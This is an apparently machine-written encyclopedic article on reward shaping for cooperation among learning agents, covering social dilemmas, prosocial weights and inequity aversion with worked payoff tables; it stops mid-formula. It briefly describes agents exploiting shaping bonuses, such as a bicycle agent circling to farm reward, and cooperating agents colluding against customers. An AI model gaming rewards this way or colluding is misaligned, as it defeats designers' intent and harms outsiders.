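# Reward shaping for other-regarding preferences in groups of AI agents

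## Agents, rewards and social dilemmas

Reward shaping for other-regarding preferences is a method of designing groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error. An agent has an other-regarding preference if its ranking of outcomes depends on others' payoffs as well as its own. The agents train on a numerical reward, and reward shaping adds terms to the reward that the task provides. Here the added terms make an agent's reward depend on what other agents receive. One such term gives an agent part of its neighbours' rewards, and another reduces its reward whenever outcomes are unequal. A related term weights a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

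Economists developed several of these terms to explain why people in laboratory games share and cooperate more than purely self-interested people would. Machine-learning researchers adopted them because selfish learners in a shared environment often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

### One learner, then several

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

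In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 (otherwise the agent stays put), entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The middle cell is then worth about 0.98, and the left cell about 0.86 because it is further from the reward. A learner has to estimate these values by acting. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted value of the state it reached.

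A second learner in the same environment disrupts this procedure. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how an agent can take the same action in the same situation and get different results because the other agent has changed its behaviour. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, an independent learner faces a Markov decision process only while the others' policies stay fixed. When they learn too, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, which makes the situation a game.

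### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The simplest games have one state and last one step, so a table of payoffs describes them completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
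| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who consider only their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two payoffs add up to 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. This total is the players' social welfare, W, which depends on whose payoffs are included.

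Players have two incentives to defect, called greed and fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines both as differences between payoffs, so neither term implies that a player has feelings. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it (5 − 3 = 2 in this game). Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting as well (1 − 0 = 1).

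*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses greed and fear to define when a two-player game counts as a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than cooperating with a defector, and more than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited (3 against 2.5 here). At least one of greed and fear must also be positive. Both are positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only greed is positive in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

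The Stag Hunt has fear without greed. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, 4 for hunting stag if both do, and 0 for hunting stag alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

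A player who deserts a partner hunting stag now loses 1, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. But fear is 3, because a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 3 less than if it had hunted hare too. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is better only when p exceeds 3/4. As Skyrms points out, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should hunt hare. The players' interests already agree, but they lack confidence in each other.

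Repetition can turn the first game into something like the second. Skyrms shows this with slightly different payoffs, and the same arithmetic works for 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability 0.6, and that each player either always defects or plays "trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. Two trigger players expect 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each. A permanent defector who meets a trigger player gets 5 once and 1 per round afterwards, for an expected total of 6.5, while the trigger player expects 1.5. Two permanent defectors expect 2.5 each. Each strategy is therefore the better reply to itself. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can thus have a cooperative equilibrium without any change to the players' preferences, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

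### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma, an environment with many states in which agents must learn whether to cooperate or defect and how to do it. Matrix games treat cooperation as a single move. In real dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues argued, cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour and comes in degrees, and each party decides while seeing only part of what the others are doing.

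To test an environment against their definition, a researcher classifies policies, rather than actions, as cooperative or defecting. The researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and counts policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting, leaving any in between unclassified. Pairs of policies drawn from the two sets then play each other, and the researcher records their long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The environment qualifies if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma in a matrix game.

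In Gathering, a game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the rival leaves more apples for the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples regrew slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, both hunters receive a reward for a capture if both are near the prey when it happens. Both games reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table, yet one change encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, and a second change did the reverse. The table therefore leaves out something that affects what agents do, presumably how hard each policy is to learn.

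### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to larger groups. They plotted the payoffs to a cooperator and a defector as two curves against the number of other players who cooperate, instead of using a table. Fear is present if defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed is present if it does so when most others cooperate. They also built two grid environments for five agents that each see only their own surroundings. In both environments, defecting gives an immediate reward but causes harm later.

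Cleanup is a public-goods problem, in which someone must make a sacrifice to provide what everyone shares. Apples grow in a field, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. How fast they grow depends on a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and they stop growing when it reaches that limit. Each episode begins with the waste at the limit, so no agent gets any reward until one goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Agents get no reward for cleaning. Each agent does better by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five stay there, no apples grow.

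Harvest is a commons problem, in which overuse destroys a resource open to all. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 |

Reducing a patch from three nearby apples to one slows regrowth tenfold, and picking every apple stops regrowth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The group does best when agents pick from dense patches and leave the last apples alone. But an agent that holds back has no guarantee that its neighbour will do the same.

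Agents in both games can also punish one another with a beam that takes 1 point of reward from the user and 50 from the target, so each use reduces the group's total reward by 51 points.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas by forcing some agents into fixed roles. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they barred some agents from sparse patches. The measured payoffs met the definition in both games. The baseline agents, ordinary selfish learners, failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

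### Shaping that preserves a game and shaping that changes it

Most reward shaping aims to speed up learning rather than to produce cooperation. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. The agent can then end up collecting these rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for steering away, and the agent drove in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 per round trip by going back and forth. If it does this forever,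 without discounting, its total reward exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

The remedy is to charge for retreat what the designer pays for advance. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In Klassen's example the potential rises by 3 with each step forward. A step forward then pays 2, a step back costs 4, and a round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before any shaping.

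Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ preserves the optimal policy, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any path, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The first term of each addition cancels the second term of the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

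Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to games. When the other agents' policies are fixed, potential-based shaping shifts all of one agent's returns by the same constant. A change of strategy that did not raise the agent's return before shaping therefore does not raise it afterward, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives the converse, that for any other form of shaping there may be environments in which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

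Reward shaping that preserves a game's equilibria can still change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game where the first of two agents chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a stage in which both agents pick an action. The reward in that stage is 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping reached the matching equilibrium 72 per cent of the time. Shaping with a potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 per cent. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0, but those agents settled on the safe reward of 9, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Lasting mismatches occurred only with a bonus that was not based on a potential. It added 10 for reaching the matching stage and 30 for a mismatch, which made a mismatch worth 30 in total and a match worth 20.

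Social preference terms are of this last sort, except that designers add them in order to change the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán takes the Prisoner's Dilemma above and gives each agent the sum of both rewards. Each player then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is the better reply to both cooperation (6 against 5) and defection (5 against 2), so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but insists that designers report it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way of solving the old one.

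Everyday reward shaping often has the same effect unintentionally. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) note that most bonuses used in practice are not potential-based, and show that who receives a bonus can determine whether agents cooperate. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks must pass ingredients across a counter. The same bonuses prevented cooperation when only the cook who acted received them, but enabled it when the two cooks shared them.

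### What counts as an improvement

A designer who changes the equilibria has to show that the new ones are better, and that involves three separate questions.

Researchers usually measure whether the group earns more by summing W over the agents in the game. Hughes and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group with mixed motives, so they also report how equally the agents share the reward and how long into an episode they keep earning it.

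The agents' own earnings don't show whether outsiders and overseers are better off. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe cooperation as a search for ways to improve joint welfare, and warn that skill at cooperating can also be used to exclude others. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The 3 that each seller earns then comes from their customers, and a W that includes the customers may reverse the ranking of the outcomes. Cooperation that harms outsiders in this way is one form of collusion.

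In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer can easily predict what self-interested players will do, because defection is better whatever the other player does and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has one equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one a pair of learners will reach. A preference term that turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt could therefore raise average earnings but make the result of any particular run harder to predict.

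## Giving an agent a share in others' rewards

The most direct way to give an agent an other-regarding preference is to add part of the group's total payoff to its own:

own payoff + λW

W is the sum of all agents' payoffs in the game, including the agent's own, and λ, the prosocial weight, is zero or more. The agent is selfish at λ = 0. As λ grows, its own payoff counts for less relative to the total. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply this objective to agents built on large language models and argue that a designer can compute the minimum weight a given interaction needs. The calculation takes a few lines for a small game.

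### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, W is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Adding λ times these totals to each player's payoff gives a new table:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 + 6λ, 3 + 6λ | 5λ, 5 + 5λ |
| Defect | 5 + 5λ, 5λ | 1 + 2λ, 1 + 2λ |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 6λ and defecting is worth 5 + 5λ, so cooperating is at least as good when λ ≥ 2. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + 2λ, so cooperating is at least as good when λ ≥ 1/3.

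The thresholds are so far apart because cooperating raises W more when the other player defects than when the other player cooperates. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's own reward by 2 and raises W by 1, from 5 to 6, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises W by 3, from 2 to 5. Greed therefore shrinks to 2 − λ and fear to 1 − 3λ, so fear reaches zero at a much smaller λ than greed does.

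Below 1/3, then, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 2 cooperation is better whatever the other player does. Between those values the game is Chicken. At λ = 1 the table reads:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 9, 9 | 5, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 5 | 3, 3 |

The best reply to a cooperator is to defect (10 against 9), and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate (5 against 3). In both pure-strategy equilibria, therefore, one player cooperates and the other exploits it. In the original game's payoffs, the exploiter gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both had stayed selfish. The cooperator has no reason to change, because defecting would raise its own payoff by 1 but lower the group's total by 3.

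So two agents with identical, moderately prosocial objectives can end up in an outcome where one gets the entire payoff, and their objectives don't determine which one. In another equilibrium, both players randomise. At λ = 1 each cooperates with probability 2/3, they both defect one time in nine, and each averages about 2.6 in original payoffs. This is fair on average, but the group's total is only slightly higher than in the lopsided outcomes (5.1 against 5). A designer who raised λ gradually and watched only W could see it jump from 2 to 5 and stop raising λ, without noticing that one agent gets all of it.

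The result is different if the four payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. A defector and a cooperator together then get 4, the same as two defectors, so cooperating with a defector adds nothing to W and no value of λ makes it worthwhile. Cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile from λ = 1/2. Above 1/2 the game is a Stag Hunt, however large λ becomes.

### The smallest weight that works

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) turns this kind of calculation into a general measure. A game's selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest possible W is a Nash equilibrium. For each change of strategy by which one player could raise its own payoff from such an outcome, the appeal factor is the player's gain divided by the resulting loss in W. The largest appeal factor is the λ needed to make that outcome an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above,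 defecting from mutual cooperation gains a player 2 and lowers W by 1, so the selfishness level is 2.

The level can rise or fall as the group grows. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives up c so that every other player gains b, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, it falls from 1 for two players to 1/7 for five, because each act of cooperation helps more players. In a public goods game, a central authority multiplies all contributions by some factor and divides the result equally. If the factor is 2, the level rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.98 for a hundred, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what it put in.

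Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they don't. One of them always gains by switching, so no outcome is an equilibrium. W is zero in every outcome, so adding λW can't change that. The level is also infinite in a version of the Tragedy of the Commons where each player takes a fraction s of a resource and receives s × (1 − the total taken). The best total to take is 1/2. If two players take 1/4 each and one of them switches to 0.26, that player gains 0.0024 and lowers the group's total reward by 0.0001, a ratio of 24. Switching to 0.251 gives a ratio of 249. The ratio grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite λ removes the incentive to take slightly too much.

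An infinite level rules out the exact optimum, but a modest weight can still bring the players close to it. Two selfish players in this game take 2/3 of the resource between them and get 89 per cent of the highest possible W. At λ = 1 they take 4/7 and get 98 per cent.

The choice of whose payoffs to include in W matters here too. Cournot competition, in which rival firms choose how much to produce, also has an infinite selfishness level, but Apt and Schäfer's W for this game includes only the firms' profits. Maximizing W requires a higher price than selfish firms would charge, so customers are worse off as the firms approach that maximum.

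When a game has a finite selfishness level, raising λ above that level keeps the optimal outcome an equilibrium, but worse equilibria can remain. At exactly λ = 2 in the first Prisoner's Dilemma, the lopsided outcomes are still equilibria because the exploiter is indifferent between its two actions. In the version with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, mutual defection is an equilibrium at every λ. Apt and Schäfer give a simpler example, in which two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can help anyone by switching alone, so even perfect altruists can stay there. Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure that would require every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that it was often infinite. Huang and colleagues also mention congestion games, a model of traffic, where other researchers have proved that altruism can do harm.

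The same formula can describe an actual transfer of reward. Apt and Schäfer show that dividing the objective by 1 + nλ, where n is the number of players, turns it into a way of redistributing the original payoffs. With two players and λ = 1, each keeps two thirds of what it earns and gives the other one third. The incentives match those in the Chicken table, but the players now receive 3.33 and 1.67 in the lopsided outcome instead of 5 and 0. Both amounts are more than the 1 each player would get from mutual defection. If a designer changes only the training objective, the agents behave the same way, but no reward is transferred and the lopsided payoffs remain 5 and 0.

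### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe the same trade-off with an angle called social value orientation (SVO). With an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the angle gives the direction in which the agent would most like to move. An angle of 0° means only its own reward counts, 45° means the two count equally, and 90° means only the other's counts. Below 0°, the agent gains from the other's losses.

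Most versions in the literature reduce to a weighted sum of the two rewards, according to Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, and this makes the conversion to λ easy. With two agents, own payoff + λW equals (1 + λ) × own payoff + λ × the other's payoff, so

tan θ = λ/(1 + λ).

The Chicken range in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from λ = 1/3 to λ = 2, covers angles from 14° to 34°. The angle stays below 45° however large λ becomes, because W always includes the agent's own payoff. Modeling an agent that weights others' payoffs above its own therefore requires a different formula.

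In larger groups, the conversion between λ and the SVO angle depends on how the designer summarises the others' rewards. In a group of five agents with λ = 1, each agent counts its own reward twice and each of the other four once. If the designer uses the average of those four rewards, that average has a weight of 4 against 2 for the agent's own reward. This gives an angle of 63°, although the agent values every other individual half as much as itself. Results for the same nominal SVO or λ are therefore hard to compare across groups of different sizes.

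Some researchers also use SVO to mean something other than a weighted sum. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) give each agent a target angle and measure the actual angle between its own reward and the average reward of the others. They then subtract from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to the difference between the two angles. With a 45° target, the penalty is zero when the agent's reward equals the others' average. This is true whether everybody receives 1 or everybody receives 100, so the penalty does not favour the larger amount, whereas a 45° weighted sum strongly favours it.

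This may help explain what McKee and colleagues found when they trained groups in which every agent had the same target, before they trained mixed groups. In Cleanup, 45° groups earned an average total of 1.1 per episode, little better than the −9.9 that selfish groups earned, while 90° groups earned 564. McKee and colleagues had tuned the strength of the penalty on 90° agents, which probably helped those groups. Even in the 90° groups, a small part of the population received most of the reward.

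### One prosocial learner in a Stag Hunt

The objective works best in games where the good outcome is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to find it. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt (4 each for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, 3 for hare), a selfish player should hunt stag only if the probability that the other will do so is above 3/4. With the prosocial weight, this threshold becomes

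(3 + 3λ)/(4 + 8λ).

Hunting stag is the better choice when the probability that the other player will also hunt stag is above a threshold. At λ = 1 the threshold is 1/2, so a player who has no idea what the other will do is indifferent. As λ grows, the threshold falls towards 3/8, because a hare hunter now bears part of the loss from leaving a stag hunter with nothing.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used this threshold to analyse learning. Each agent starts with a belief about what its partner will do, chooses the better action under that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner does. If both start above their thresholds, they hunt stag, become more confident in each other, and keep hunting stag. If both start below, they settle on hare. If one starts above and the other below, the result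 depends on which agent's belief crosses its threshold first.

A lower threshold for one agent is enough to shift these odds. Suppose that starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a prosocial agent weights both rewards equally, which gives it a threshold of 3/8. In the game above, pairs would then start as follows:

| Prosocial agents in the pair | Both start with stag | Both start with hare | One of each |
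| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Two | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of pairs that are certain to settle on hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that a sufficiently prosocial agent guarantees the good outcome. But when hunting hare earns the same reward whatever the partner does, as it does here, the guarantee holds only if the agent gives no weight to its own reward.

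Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea on reinforcement learners in a similar game, where hunting together gave a reward of 2, foraging gave 1, and the loss from hunting alone varied. They trained 300 pairs in each condition for 400 rounds and averaged behaviour over the last 50. Agents were either selfish or prosocial, meaning that they weighted the two rewards equally. Selfish pairs did poorly, and the larger the loss from hunting alone, the less often pairs reached the good equilibrium. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. A designer who controls only one agent and cares only about its reward may therefore still do better to make it prosocial.

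With five agents, the effect depended on which agents played together. Each agent chose one action and used it with all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents each played only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When everyone played with everyone, a single prosocial agent had little influence, since each of the others had one hunter among its four partners.

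In a third five-player game, each agent chose an effort level from 0 to 5. Effort reduced the agent's own reward, and the group's return depended on the lowest effort anyone made. Coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the return was high. Extra effort from one agent is wasted if another is doing less, so even an agent that cares about the group has no reason to try harder alone.

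Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of neural-network agents on 5 × 5 grids. In a game they call Harvest (not the commons problem of that name), picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point, and picking a mature one gives both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial improved results, because if it waits for plants to mature, its partner easily learns to wait too. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial had little effect. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, so an agent exploring at random usually meets it alone and loses points. Even a prosocial agent therefore learns to avoid it. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to save its partner from being caught alone.

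Stag Hunts are the favourable case because a selfish partner who learns to expect stag hunting also wants to hunt stag, so the prosocial agent only has to get the pair started. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same agent would cooperate every time, and a selfish partner would learn to defect, getting 5 and leaving it with 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk and add that even in a Stag Hunt, it is better to be selfish if the partner doesn't adapt.

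### When agents share everything

If a large λ removes the incentive to defect, a designer might give every agent the group's total reward. All agents then have the same incentives, and any outcome with the highest W is an equilibrium. However, the agents can still face a severe learning problem.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) studied teams that learn from one joint reward and named one of the failures the "lazy agent" problem. For example, if one agent has learned to collect 10 apples per episode while its teammate wanders about, both receive 10, and training reinforces the teammate's wandering even though it produced none of the apples. If the teammate tries to help and gets in the way, the total drops to 8, and training discourages it from trying again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the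 same process, in which an agent stops exploring because its exploration would disturb a partner that already has a useful policy.

Increasing λ can change the behaviour of a free rider, which gains by letting others work. An agent that is lazy in this way instead loses reward by being idle, since its reward is the team's, but it has not discovered that it could contribute. A larger λ makes this harder to discover. McKee and colleagues describe a variant in which a few agents stop pursuing their own task and do all the work that benefits the group, whoever else is present.

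Both stem from the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions produced a reward, which gets worse as the group grows. Suppose one agent's action adds 1 to the total reward, while each agent's reward also varies between episodes for unrelated and independent reasons, with a standard deviation of 10. The total then has a standard deviation of about 22 for five agents and 100 for a hundred, so the agent needs about 20 times as many episodes in the larger group to detect the effect with equal confidence. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that limited vision adds to the difficulty, because an agent often can't see what its teammates did to change the shared reward.

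If λ is fixed, an agent's own reward carries a smaller share of the total weight as more agents join. At λ = 1, its own reward has twice the weight of any other agent's, but in a group of a hundred that is only 2 parts in 101. Using the average reward instead of the total, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did in their effort game, keeps this share from becoming negligible.

When one designer trains the whole team, technical remedies are available. Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to split the team's expected reward into parts, one for each agent to learn from, and this improved results across a range of tasks. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) estimated whether each agent's observations were causally related to the team's reward, and penalised agents whose observations were not.

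A simpler remedy is to share less. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much sharing two seven-agent environments need. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are versions of the Harvest and Cleanup games described earlier. Willis and colleagues first trained agents selfishly, so that they began with bad habits, and then increased in stages the share of reward that each agent passed to the others. Five independent runs gave these average group totals, with the shares converted to λ:

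| Weight on own reward : each other agent's | λ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 : 1 | 1/2 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 5 : 2 | 2/3 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2 : 1 | 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 5 : 3 | 3/2 | 524 | 4,289 |

The totals stop rising at a λ of about 2/3 in Commons Harvest and 1 in Clean Up, and differences beyond those points are within the variation between runs. In a separate test, which started from agents with no experience of other agents, sharing at these levels did better than giving everyone the full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned more easily because they could still see the effect of their actions in their own rewards. With five runs per setting, the evidence for an advantage over full sharing is only suggestive, but the jump in totals between a λ of 1/2 and 2/3 in Commons Harvest is large.

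The behaviour behind the totals resembles the Chicken equilibrium. In a recorded Clean Up game before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got all its reward from the others. Under a prosocial weight without transfers, the same behaviour would leave it with no reward of its own.

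Two other findings show the limits of sharing. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups earned less in total than one trained agent on its own, so all seven agents would have been better off if six had stayed out of the way and taken a share of the seventh's reward. In a third environment, where agents choose between kinds of mushroom, sharing slightly reduced the total reward. Willis and colleagues concluded that this environment was not a social dilemma, since selfish agents already had good reason to eat the mushrooms that benefited everyone.

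In all of these experiments, agents need to know how much reward the others receive, an assumption Wei and colleagues state explicitly. This information is rarely available outside a simulator. A simulator can supply it during training, and an agent no longer needs it once it stops learning. But that agent has learned what benefited its training partners. If it then meets agents from other companies with different goals, it has to guess what benefits them. An agent that is still learning when it meets them has to rely on whatever rewards they report.

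Even honest reports may be in different units. Suppose the column player in the original Prisoner's Dilemma records its rewards on a scale ten times larger. Mutual cooperation now totals 3 + 30 = 33, while the outcome in which the row player cooperates and the column player defects totals 0 + 50 = 50. Judged by these totals, the best outcome for the group is now the one in which the row player is exploited, and a λ of just 1/39 is enough to make the row player accept it. If agents act on reported rewards, the designers of the other agents have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

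## Penalising unequal rewards

A prosocial weight adds up payoffs without regard to who receives them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at λ = 1, that allowed an equilibrium in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. Inequity aversion addresses the gap itself. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the standard formula to explain why people share fairly evenly in bargaining experiments yet accept very unequal outcomes in competitive markets. For n players with payoffs x, player i's utility is

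Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over all the other players j. The envy term, with weight α, penalises player i for every player who is ahead of it, and the guilt term, with weight β, for every player who is behind. As with greed and fear, the names don't imply feelings. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalty comparable across group sizes. A player isn't penalised for inequality among the others, or for inequality between the group and people outside it.

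Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. A player who is ahead and gives the other player a dollar narrows the gap by two dollars, so at β = 0.5 it is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. At β = 1 it would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25, and they find that some people behave this way. These are assumptions about people, and a designer can choose other values.

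### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the penalty changes only the two unequal outcomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| Defect | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − 5β and cooperating yields 3, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once β reaches 0.4. Cooperating against a defector yields −5α and defecting yields 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the values of α and β, and the game is a Stag Hunt when β is above 0.4.

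The prosocial weight removed fear first and left greed, which turned the same game into Chicken. Penalising unequal rewards works in the opposite order. The guilt term reduces greed to 2 − 5β, while the envy term raises fear to 1 + 5α. This rules out equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, but the agents now have to trust each other to cooperate.

How much trust they need depends on both terms. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better when p exceeds

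(1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1).

At β = 0.6 and α = 0, a player should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above 1/2. At α = 1, the threshold is 6/7. Envy therefore makes it riskier to cooperate first, because a player who cooperates alone loses payoff and also incurs a penalty for being behind. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β puts the threshold at 4/5 or higher for a person with β = 0.6. A designer can avoid this added risk by setting α to zero.

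The same pattern appears in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, where there is no greed to remove. A selfish player hunts stag only if it thinks the other player is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. Setting β to 0.6 lowers this threshold to 52 per cent, and setting α to 1 with β at 0 raises it to 86 per cent.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that everyone's payoff arrives at once. In a game with many steps, one agent may eat an apple now and another a moment later, and a step-by-step comparison would charge each of them in turn for a gap that hardly exists. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running record of its recent rewards, called a smoothed reward trace:

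eᵢ(t) = δeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

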